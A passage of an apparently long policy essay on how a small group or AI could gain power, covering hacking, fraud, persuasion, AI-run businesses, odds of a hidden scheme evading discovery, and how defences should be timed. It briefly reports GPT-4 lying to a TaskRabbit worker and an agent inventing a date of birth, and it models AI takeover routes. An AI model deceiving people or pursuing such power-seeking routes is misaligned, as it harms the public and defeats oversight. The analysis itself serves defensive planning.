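People remember these cases largely because they succeeded, so they are a biased sample. If 100 small expeditions set out, each with a 2% chance of conquering an empire, there would be about a 60% chance that at least two succeeded. Histories would mostly cover the successes, and readers couldn't tell from those accounts that each expedition had only a 2% chance.

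Kokotajlo denies that he picked only convenient examples. He hadn't heard of Albuquerque when he began his essay, but he predicted that a third conqueror from the same period would exist, looked for one and found Albuquerque. He also argues that three such successes from one small region can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures. But he was searching for a success, and Spain and Portugal launched so many expeditions that a cluster of successes is less surprising than it looks.

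There were also plenty of failures, including seven in one region within 35 years. The governor of Cuba had sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés in 1520. In 1528 Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, having missed his destination by 1,500 miles, according to The American Scholar's *A Long Walk in the New World*. Four of them eventually reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto brought about 600 men to Florida in 1539, died on the expedition and left no lasting conquest. *The Western Invasion* lists five more failures: a mission in 1549, a colony in the late 1550s and three other efforts between 1560 and 1563.

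Kokotajlo could fairly reply that Florida had no empire to capture. A small force seems to gain most where it can take over a working organisation. Cortés and Pizarro each seized a ruler whom many people were used to obeying, so their conquests partly resembled coups. Where power was divided, the Spaniards usually took much longer. They began their conquest of the Maya in the 1520s and captured the last independent Maya kingdom only in 1697.

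Failures also weaken the case for code-breaking. German code-breakers read many of the Allies' convoy signals in 1942 and early 1943, but Germany still lost the Battle of the Atlantic. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and at least as many others have started and stopped. These failures are harder to interpret, because several of the states that stopped, such as Sweden, did so largely for political reasons.

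The historical evidence best supports the claim that building a bomb requires fuel plants, since the Soviet Union had to build them even with a stolen design. The coup data also support the claim that a small group can quickly take control of military force that others paid for, if it starts inside the state. However, the success rate is much less certain than the 50% figure suggests. Little evidence supports the idea that an outsider can do the same through skill alone. Cortés had ships, the name of a powerful king and an existing war to join. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but no army or state to take over, and it achieved far less.

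An AI's starting position may therefore matter as much as its intelligence. A system that already advises ministers or controls an army's drones would start with roughly the access that coup plotters have, while one running on rented computers would first have to get that access by breaking in or finding insiders willing to help it.

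## How one route pays for another

An actor without physical capital can rent machines, buy them, steal them, or persuade whoever controls them to use them on its behalf. Nvidia, for example, designs the most widely used AI chips but has no factory to make them, so it pays TSMC to do it. An actor with few machines could start with a cheap route, such as hacking, and spend the proceeds on more expensive ones.

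An owner who rents out capital can withdraw it. In the spring of 2020 Huawei, the Chinese technology company, sold more smartphones than any other firm, many with chips that it had designed and TSMC had made. American export rules stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei that September, and within a year Huawei had dropped out of the world's top five phone makers, though it still had its chip designers.

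### What each conversion requires

| Conversion | Identity | Agreement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to computers into money | None to hold stolen digital currency, though most exchanges check who is selling | None with the victim; dealers for large sums | Minutes to take; months or years to launder |
| Money into computing | An account and a way to pay | Standard terms, accepted online | Minutes to days |
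| Money into hired people | A person or company to act as employer | A contract or a one-off fee | Hours for an errand; weeks for permanent staff |
| Money into a rented laboratory or factory | A customer the supplier will accept | A contract for each job, often with questions about its purpose | Weeks to months |
| Trust into authority | A name or role that others recognise | A decision by somebody who already has the authority | Often months or years |

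An AI acting alone needs a person to sign its contracts, and that person can back out, demand more money or go to the police.

Money also buys some things much more easily than others. A thief who stole $10 million and kept half after laundering could pay 50 people $50,000 a year for two years, but the same $5 million would cover only 0.02% of the cost of a leading chip factory.

### Shops run by AI

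The most direct evidence on whether AI can turn money into a working organisation comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that has AI agents run real businesses. In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a version of Claude, called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, better tools and a rule requiring Claudius to research prices before quoting them largely eliminated the loss-making weeks.

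Claudius still needed people to stock the shelves, and Anthropic made it check with a human before every purchase. It was also easy to fool. One employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for its AI boss, and Claudius announced that a member of staff was the new chief executive. It offered another employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An AI that handles money and hires strangers would meet people with much stronger reasons to cheat it.

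Andon Labs then rented a shop in San Francisco for three years and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff. But Andon Labs was the legal employer and guaranteed the workers' pay. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look the policy up. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

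By September 2026, about five months after the shop opened, Luna had $60,000 left, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). If the shop kept losing $8,000 a month, it would run out of money in spring 2027, about two years before the lease ends. A clerk said the job was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist.

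Mona, an AI agent based on Google's Gemini, was much better at setting up a café in Stockholm than at running it day to day. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff. The agent also screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made job offers (Fortune, 2026). But it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and, as Willison (2026) notes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 120 eggs, although the café had no stove.

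In about its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up. It had not recovered by November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

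In its latest test, Andon Labs had three of the strongest models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business. All 15 businesses lost money (Andon Labs, *Make Me a Million-Bench*). *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
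| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Together the businesses spent about $3,570, not counting the cost of running the models, and took in $826, or 23 cents for each dollar spent. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it was the least active, and it turned away willing customers.

Fable came closer to a profit than its losses suggest. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, while businesses run by people typically manage about 4%. At 4%, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640 against costs of about $1,710, not counting the cost of computing or of filling the extra orders. The test was also very short, and its rules banned unsolicited messages to customers.

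AI agents do far better at running simulated shops than real ones. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but simulated results are a poor guide to how well an agent would run a real shop.

Identity was an obstacle even though Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts, debit cards and payment service. Astra refused to accept websites' terms on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Fable would not enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, but Neon made one up twice. Some of these agents' limits therefore come from training, which another developer could change.

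These results are discouraging for an actor that wants to earn money by running an ordinary business. They matter less for one that has already stolen money, because it needs to spend the money usefully, not make a profit. Mona's permits, supplier accounts and job interviews are better evidence of whether an actor could do that than Mona's losses are. But Andon Labs provided a lawful company and a clean source of funds, and a thief would have to find both.

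### Paying people for single tasks

An actor can get an errand done without becoming an employer. In a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, after telling the worker that it had poor eyesight. A researcher helped it use the site. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, lets AI agents book and pay people for physical tasks. In its early weeks, far more people offered to work than agents offered jobs, so the site was better evidence of people's willingness to do such work than of what agents could accomplish by hiring them.

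People can do small jobs without knowing what the jobs are for, just as the staff of the fake Russian research centre apparently didn't know who employed them. But splitting a project into innocent-looking tasks works better for deliveries than for research. A laboratory team has to share what it knows to solve problems, and someone who understands the work well enough to do that may also figure out its purpose.

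### How long a scheme can stay hidden

A hostile actor that builds up resources in secret risks discovery every month. If the chance of discovery is q each month and the months are independent, the chance of staying hidden for n months is (1 − q)^n.

| Risk of discovery each month | Still hidden after 1 month | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 89% | 70% |
| 5% | 95% | 54% | 16% |
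| 20% | 80% | 7% | 0.03% |

If a scheme has a 5% risk of being discovered each month, it will probably stay hidden for one month but not for three years. To have an even chance of staying hidden for three years, the actor would have to reduce the risk to 1.9% a month. This is a major disadvantage for secret factories and long laboratory projects.

Fast routes can be easier to detect, so speed doesn't guarantee safety. An intruder with a 20% risk of discovery each day would have a 57% chance of going undetected for two and a half days, roughly as long as OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face. The chance of going undetected for 30 days would be about 0.1%.

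Nobody knows the real monthly risk of being caught, and that uncertainty helps the slow schemes. If half of them run a 1% risk and the other half 9%, the average is still 5%, but about 36% would remain hidden after three years instead of 16%. Nearly all of those would be the careful ones, so defenders who learn only from the schemes they catch would think hiding is harder than it is.

An actor can also work in the open and hide only its purpose. Volkswagen's factories and cars were in plain view, yet its diesel cars ran software that cheated emissions tests for about six years before American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. A company that openly built robots, paid its taxes and had real customers might also run for years without arousing suspicion. Slow physical routes are therefore most dangerous when the actor has a lawful reason to own the machines, which favours states and established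 companies over an AI in hiding.

### Three practical objections

Critics think AI takeover scenarios skip over the hard parts. They doubt that more intelligence would greatly speed up research, that an AI could quickly build new weapons, and that it could get large groups of people to follow it.

The critics point out that the number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years, with no obvious matching rise in the rate of progress. Several scientists often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that discoveries have to wait for earlier ideas and data. They also consider AlphaZero a misleading example, because a board game has fixed rules and the players can see the whole position.

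This objection holds up well for biology and materials, where AI has sped up design much more than testing, but not for mathematics, as the Navier–Stokes proof showed. It also barely applies to hacking and fraud, which need no new science. AI research is the hardest case to judge, because nobody knows how far better thinking can replace large experiments.

As examples of slow weapons development, the critics cite the F-35 fighter, which took about 15 years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, which took about ten years to build and fit out. They argue that an AI would need years to develop anything as new as a molecular factory, and would struggle to hide the work. The atomic bomb and Willow Run were much faster, but both needed the backing of a rich state. The objection is therefore strong against an AI that invents and builds its own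 weapons, but weak against one that takes over existing weapons, as coup plotters do, or becomes indispensable to an army that has them.

The critics note that leaders such as Napoleon won followers through personal presence and a record of success, which an AI on a screen would lack. If it used a human front man, it would depend on him to keep its followers loyal, and governments could freeze its accounts if it relied on money instead. The weak results of mass persuasion support the critics' view, as does the café, where Andon Labs had to employ people on the AI's behalf.

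However, an actor may not need people's devotion. Most employees work for wages, and advisers have often held great power through a ruler who kept the title. An AI adviser might gain power the same way. The critics also ask where an AI would learn to handle people. Models have since changed thousands of people's opinions and persuaded people to sign petitions, so they have some of the skill, but nobody has shown that they can hold a group together under pressure.

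### One chain or many

The usual answer to such objections is that an actor needs only one chain of steps from what it has to what it wants. If a dozen advanced technologies could give it a decisive lead, it just has to find one where intelligence can replace most of the experiments.

The counter-argument is that a chain fails if any step fails, so the probabilities multiply. A chain might run from stolen money to rented computing, then to a company, hired staff and a factory. If each of those five steps had a 70% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

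Both arguments are correct, and which matters more depends on how often the actor can try. With ten independent chains of that kind, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.17)¹⁰, or about 84%. With two independent attempts at each step, a single chain's chance of working rises from 17% to 62%.

Retrying takes time, though, which gives others longer to discover the scheme. Suppose second attempts stretch it from five months to ten, with a 5% risk of discovery each month. The chance of finishing undiscovered would rise only from 13% to 37%. That is still a large gain, so an actor that can fail without being noticed has good reason to keep trying. Where the first failure alerts everyone, as a botched coup does, the 17% is the better estimate.

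The weakest assumption in the case for many chains is that they succeed or fail independently. If all ten have to pass the same first step, such as getting money past an identity check, the actor's overall chance falls from 84% to 66%. It can't exceed the 70% chance of passing that step, however many chains there are. If defenders cut that 70% to 20%, the overall chance drops to 19%. The same cut at a step that only one chain uses would lower it from 66% to about 64%.

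### Where the chains meet

Payments are the most widely shared step, because almost every purchase or wage goes through a bank, a card company or a digital-currency exchange. Most payments also involve identity checks. Cloud computing is nearly as common, since an actor without its own chips has to rent or steal them to do a lot of thinking. Specialist suppliers matter on fewer routes, but they are harder to replace. A laboratory project may depend on a few firms that make a particular material, and a leading chip factory depends on ASML.

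All 12 sales in Andon Labs' test came through Google ads, so Google could have cut off the only working source of customers for all 15 businesses.

An actor can get around every shared step. Digital currency lets an AI hold money without an account, and a group with its own chips can run an open-weight model without a cloud company. Hacking often needs no supplier. The shared steps therefore help defenders least against hacking, the first link in many chains, and most against the later links, where an actor turns money into equipment.

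A supplier also sees only its own part of a chain. The bank sees a payment, the cloud company sees a busy account and the laboratory sees an order, and each of these may look ordinary. They would have to share information to catch the combination, which privacy law and commercial rivalry discourage.

AI companies see more than most, because their models may help with every step. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped suspected bioweapons research by users of Claude. A week later, Reuters revealed that the company had set up its own biology laboratory, where Claude was to guide robots through experiments, according to Phelan (2026), in *While Issuing Warnings About AI-Made Bioweapons, Anthropic Quietly Set Up an AI-Run*. An outsider who wanted to combine a model, computing and a laboratory would have to get past several suppliers, but someone who controlled such a company,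 or an AI that had gained control of its systems, would already have all three.

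## Ranking the routes and timing the defences

Defenders can't guard every route to power equally well, so they need to know which ones will open first and how long each defence takes to build. The table ranks the routes for a small group that rents a strong AI model and has almost no other resources. It orders them by how soon each could give the group real leverage, meaning enough power to make a government or a large company change course. The severity column shows how each route would rank if its worst plausible outcome counted for more than its speed.

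| Place by speed | Route | Cost to begin | Wait for results | Ceiling | Place by severity | Support for the place by speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breaking into computers | $168 for a median run on AISI's hardest range | Hours or days | Whatever the machines hold or control, until owners regain them | 3 | Strong |
| 2 | Theft and fraud | $0.37 to $2.39 per simulated theft | Days to take the money; months or years to launder it | About $1.5 billion in the largest theft | 8 | Strong for taking money, weaker for keeping it |
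| 3 | Persuasion | About 5 cents per conversation, plus an audience | Minutes for a small favour; years for a leader's trust | Near zero in contested elections; high with one well-placed person | 6 | Judgement |
| 4 | Code-breaking | Perhaps millions of dollars | Days or weeks, if a weakness exists | Very high for a secret break in a common cipher | 5 | Judgement |
| 5 | AI research | A large data centre to compete | Months | Potentially very high, since better AI helps with other routes | 2 | Judgement |
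| 6 | Biological misuse | Uncertain; rented laboratories may lower it | Probably years | Possibly mass death, with little control | 1 | Judgement |
| 7 | Trading | A brokerage account and a stake | Years | Billions of dollars a year | 9 | Strong |
| 8 | Materials | Up to $35 billion for a leading chip factory | Typically 10 to 20 years | Very high for a product others can't replace | 7 | Strong |
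| 9 | Robots and factories | Factories, mines and power stations | Several years for the first doubling | Probably the highest | 4 | Strong for being late, weak for the date |

The evidence is strongest for the top and bottom of the table. Breaking into computers comes first because AI agents have done it, in tests and at Hugging Face. The best-protected targets may be safe for now, since GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges but none of the elite ones in Irregular's tests with real software and hardware. Factories come last because nobody has found a way to build them in weeks.

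The middle of the table could easily be wrong. Persuasion would rank first for an AI that already advises a minister, but much lower for an unknown AI with no audience. Biological misuse might belong higher, because the best trial of AI help for novices used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

The order would also differ for other actors. AI research would rank near the top for a company that already owns a large data centre, and it is probably speeding up such companies now. A state with its own factories could use the bottom two routes much sooner than a small group could.

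Weighting the ranking by severity moves biology from sixth place to first. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to online crime in 2024, according to the FBI. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so an attack that killed a million people would count as a loss of $13 trillion. The expected annual loss from such an attack would exceed the reported losses from online crime if its chance were above about one in 800 a year. Nobody can estimate the chance well enough to say whether it is that high. Robots and factories move up the ranking less than their worst case suggests, because slow growth gives rivals time to respond.

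### When to start

The order in which threats arrive is a poor guide to which defence to start first, because defences take very different times to build. The *defence lead time* is the time from deciding on a measure to having it work at scale. The rule is

latest start = expected arrival − defence lead time

Suppose a government expects a wave of AI hacking in July 2028 and needs six months to prepare for it. It also expects a biological threat in January 2032, which takes five years to prepare for. The government can wait until January 2028 to start on the hacking defence, but it has to start on the biological defence by January 2027. If it finished the hacking defence in July 2028 and only then started on the biological one, the biological defence would be ready in July 2033, 18 months too late.

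Planning for the expected date is risky, since the threat may well come sooner. If there is a 10% chance that the biological threat arrives by January 2030, a government that will accept only a 10% risk of being late should have started in January 2025. Defences can also take longer to build than planned, since some building projects take several times as long as the typical one.

Cryptography is a real example of an arrival date moving earlier. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public. They had planned to move their own systems to newer ciphers several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, in OpenAI's *Joint statement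 on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, eight large technology companies had backed the US government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible.

The newer ciphers exist because NIST, the US standards agency, started a competition for them in 2016 to prepare for quantum computers. It published the first standards in 2024. If it had waited for the AI discoveries and still taken eight years, the standards would have arrived in 2034.

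Defenders need to start even earlier when a cipher protects secrets, because somebody can record an encrypted message today and read it once the cipher fails. The mathematician Michele Mosca pointed out that they should subtract both the time needed to replace the cipher and the time the secrets must stay secret from the date it will fail. If a cipher will fail in 2035, replacing it takes five years, and medical records must stay private for ten, the replacement had to start by 2020.

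### Fixing software and checking payments

Installing fixes is the quickest defence against hacking, but attackers have become quicker. The security firm Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that criminals were known to be using. AI finds flaws cheaply, so most of the cost of this defence is staff time for checking and installing fixes.

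Access to the best models gives defenders a head start of a few months. AISI calls the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up a "preparation time". In October 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called the present a "defender's window" and urged governments to require AI developers, model hosts and their users to secure the systems they control. A few months is long enough for an organisation that needs 55 days to install a fix, but much too short to replace old code.

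Google's experience with Android shows how long replacing code takes. Mistakes in handling memory accounted for 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019. Google then wrote more of its new code in programming languages that prevent such mistakes, and the share fell to 24% by 2024. Mathematical proofs could rule out more kinds of flaw, and AI is making these proofs easier to produce. Owners would still have to install the proven software on old equipment, which could take longer than writing the proof.

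Payment controls can limit what thieves gain. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a payment, up to £85,000 each. Banks can also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. Parliament passed the law behind the refunds in June 2023, about 16 months before they began. There is little evidence that the refund rule works. The trade body UK Finance recorded 20% fewer cases in 2024 but only 2% less money stolen, and the rule applied for less than three months of that year. Banks bear most of the direct cost, and fraudsters stole about £450 million this way in Britain in 2024. The controls don't help with stolen digital currency unless exchanges apply similar checks.

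### Screening, clean air and vaccines

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. The software is free, so the main expense is staff to investigate the orders it flags. A company can start checking orders within months, but making every company do so takes far longer. American health officials published voluntary guidance in 2010, and 14 years later federal policy still covered only purchases made with government research money.

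DNA screening also has to keep up with AI. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software. They worked with screening companies for about ten months to improve the software, which then caught 97% of the designs most likely to work. Checks on DNA orders don't cover everyone who hires a laboratory to do experiments, so those laboratories also need to check their customers and the purpose of the work. A careful group might still find a supplier that doesn't check.

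Cleaner indoor air would help against any airborne disease, including a new one. During a measles epidemic in Pennsylvania in 1941, about 13% of susceptible children caught the disease in schools with ultraviolet lamps, compared with 54% in schools without them. Later trials found much less benefit, perhaps because children also caught infections on buses and at home. The evidence therefore favours cleaning the air in many places at once. American commercial buildings have about 97 billion square feet of floor space, so even at an assumed $2 a square foot, treating all of it would cost nearly $200 billion. Hospitals and care homes would be a cheaper place to start.

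Vaccine factories take about three years to set up. Britain signed an agreement with Moderna in December 2022, and the company opened its plant at Harwell, near Oxford, in September 2025. Germany reserved capacity at existing companies, agreeing in 2022 to pay them up to €2.9 billion by 2029 to stay ready to make 80 million doses a year. Spare capacity shortens the wait for doses once scientists have a vaccine, but it doesn't shorten clinical trials. Clean air could slow the spread while the trials run.

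### Large computing clusters and shared checks

A government can find out fairly quickly who owns enough chips to compete in AI research. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. The first reports were due within 90 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reporting costs companies little, but it shows only that the chips exist. To learn what the chips are doing, a government would need inspectors or new features in the chips, and new chips take years to design and install.

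No reporting rule of this size would catch a small group running an open-weight model. Identity checks on people who rent computing power would do more against such groups and guard several routes at once. Governments have been slow to require them. A US presidential order of January 2021 called for such checks on foreign customers, and the Commerce Department took three years just to propose a rule.

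AI companies can add a shared check faster by monitoring how people and the companies' own agents use their models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That is a lot for a company short of chips, but monitoring takes months rather than years to add, and it could interrupt hacking, fraud and biological misuse. It does not protect against misuse of models that people run themselves.

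### Applying the rule

The next table applies the rule to these defences. The arrival dates are assumptions, except for April 2027, which is roughly when open-weight models would match the best closed models of late 2026 at hacking if the recent gap between the two continued. The lead times are rough judgements of how long a determined government would need, and some past efforts took longer.

| Defence | Lead time | Assumed arrival of the threat | Latest start |
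|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing known flaws faster | 6 months | April 2027 | October 2026 |
| Stronger payment controls | 16 months | April 2027 | December 2025 |
| Moving critical software to safer languages | 5 years | April 2027 | April 2022 |
| Reporting of large computing clusters | 3 months | January 2028 | October 2027 |
| Identity checks on computing customers | 4 years | January 2028 | January 2024 |
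| Compulsory screening of DNA orders and laboratory customers | 3 years | January 2030 | January 2027 |
| New vaccine factory | 3 years | January 2030 | January 2027 |
| Cleaner air in most public buildings | 7 years | January 2030 | January 2023 |

Many of the start dates have already passed. A late defence is still worth building because attacks won't stop after the first one. But defenders also need something that works sooner, such as disconnecting old equipment from the internet while they replace its software. Reporting of computing clusters has the latest start date, but it is cheap, so a government gains little by waiting.

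Even the lowest-ranked route, through robots and factories, requires some early work on defences. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and essential parts of chip production across democratic countries so that nobody can control them all. Chip factories take years to build, so a country that waited until robots started multiplying would be too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that agreements to share power are feasible only before anyone knows who will have most of it, and no later AI system could make up for missing that chance.

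### What the AI companies chose to track

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangers they test for. These lists are closer to the severity ranking than to the speed ranking, since all of them include biology and AI research and none has a separate category for ordinary fraud.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, in 2023, tracked four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and AI acting autonomously. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on their use in political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It didn't explain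 which of the five tests persuasion failed, but a gradual change in public opinion would hardly count as instantaneous. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion.

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes the concern that people could misuse models to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company still calls the category exploratory. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments that measure how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries.

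OpenAI has since partly reversed its decision. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, includes harmful manipulation, also as an exploratory category. OpenAI thinks watching for misuse after release often works better than testing models beforehand. This makes sense for influence campaigns, whose success depends mostly on reaching an audience. Monitoring would be much less likely to catch a model that slowly steered one leader's decisions.

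Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the start-date rule, because it considers how hard each threat is to defend against. It recommends how tightly companies should guard dangerous models against theft. One reason it gives for guarding models that could help with biological and similar weapons is that defences are hard to build. Google expects automated defence and social adaptation to reduce the harm from hacking, and expects the harm from manipulation to come more slowly. The framework still recommends the same level of security for all three. It recommends stricter security only for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research, because a thief could use one to develop the other dangerous abilities.

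Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. It has none for hacking or persuasion. Anthropic describes the policy as covering the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and deals with other risks elsewhere. Because the research threshold covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, this policy's list is the only one of these lists that clearly includes the slow physical routes. However, Anthropic currently tests only for AI research.

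OpenAI's experience so far supports ranking hacking as the fastest route. In September 2026, it gave a model its highest danger rating, "Critical", for the first time, because of the model's hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

### Buying time

A government can also try to delay the threat. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that Anthropic then disabled both models for all its customers, presumably because it couldn't quickly check everyone's nationality. Officials worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia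 could misuse advanced models (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

The withdrawal gained 18 days, which was long enough to improve two models' safeguards but only about a third of the 55 days that organisations needed to fix half of the flaws under attack. The order applied only to Anthropic's models, so attackers could have used a rival's. It also took the models away from defenders who were using them to find flaws. The order may matter more as a precedent, because it showed that a government could take a leading model off the market within a day, although nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

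Anthropic itself chose a longer delay in November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt to development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants laws that slow the most advanced work and limits that stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement.

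Pausing releases reduces misuse by customers but does less to prevent accidents inside a company. The research prototype that OpenAI mainly blames for the Hugging Face intrusion had never been on sale. A pause by one company also lasts only as long as rivals stay behind. Anthropic warns in its policy that if only careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections could set the pace.

### Ranking or general resilience

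Some people doubt that anyone can know the order of the threats well enough to plan around it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, recommend resilience, meaning measures that limit harm in many possible futures. These measures include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. Critics of the companies' frameworks expect very fast progress instead, but they make a related argument. They think defending only against attacks one can describe in detail will fail against an AI that finds others.

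Broad defences can protect against threats they weren't designed for. NIST adopted new ciphers to prepare for quantum computers, and they ended up protecting against flaws that AI found. Clean air similarly protects against airborne diseases that a vaccine for one particular disease would not.

The value of the ranking depends on how confidently the defender can predict the threat. A defender might face three equally harmful threats, only one of which will arrive, and have the budget for one defence. A specialised defence prevents 90% of the harm from one threat, while a general one prevents 40% of the harm from any of them. If all three threats are equally likely, the specialised defence prevents 30% of the expected harm and the general one prevents 40%. Specialising becomes better once the defender is more than about 44% sure which threat will arrive, because 44% of 90% is about 40%.

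Confidence that high seems reasonable for hacking over the next year, but not for the routes in the middle of the table. This favours spending on software defences now and on broad measures against the other routes.

A limited budget forces governments to rank the routes, despite objections to ranking them at all. Few resilience projects protect against everything. Backups help with recovery from hacking, for example, but limiting the spread of disease takes other measures, such as air filters. A government that pays for backups this year and filters in three years' time has in effect ranked hacking ahead of disease.
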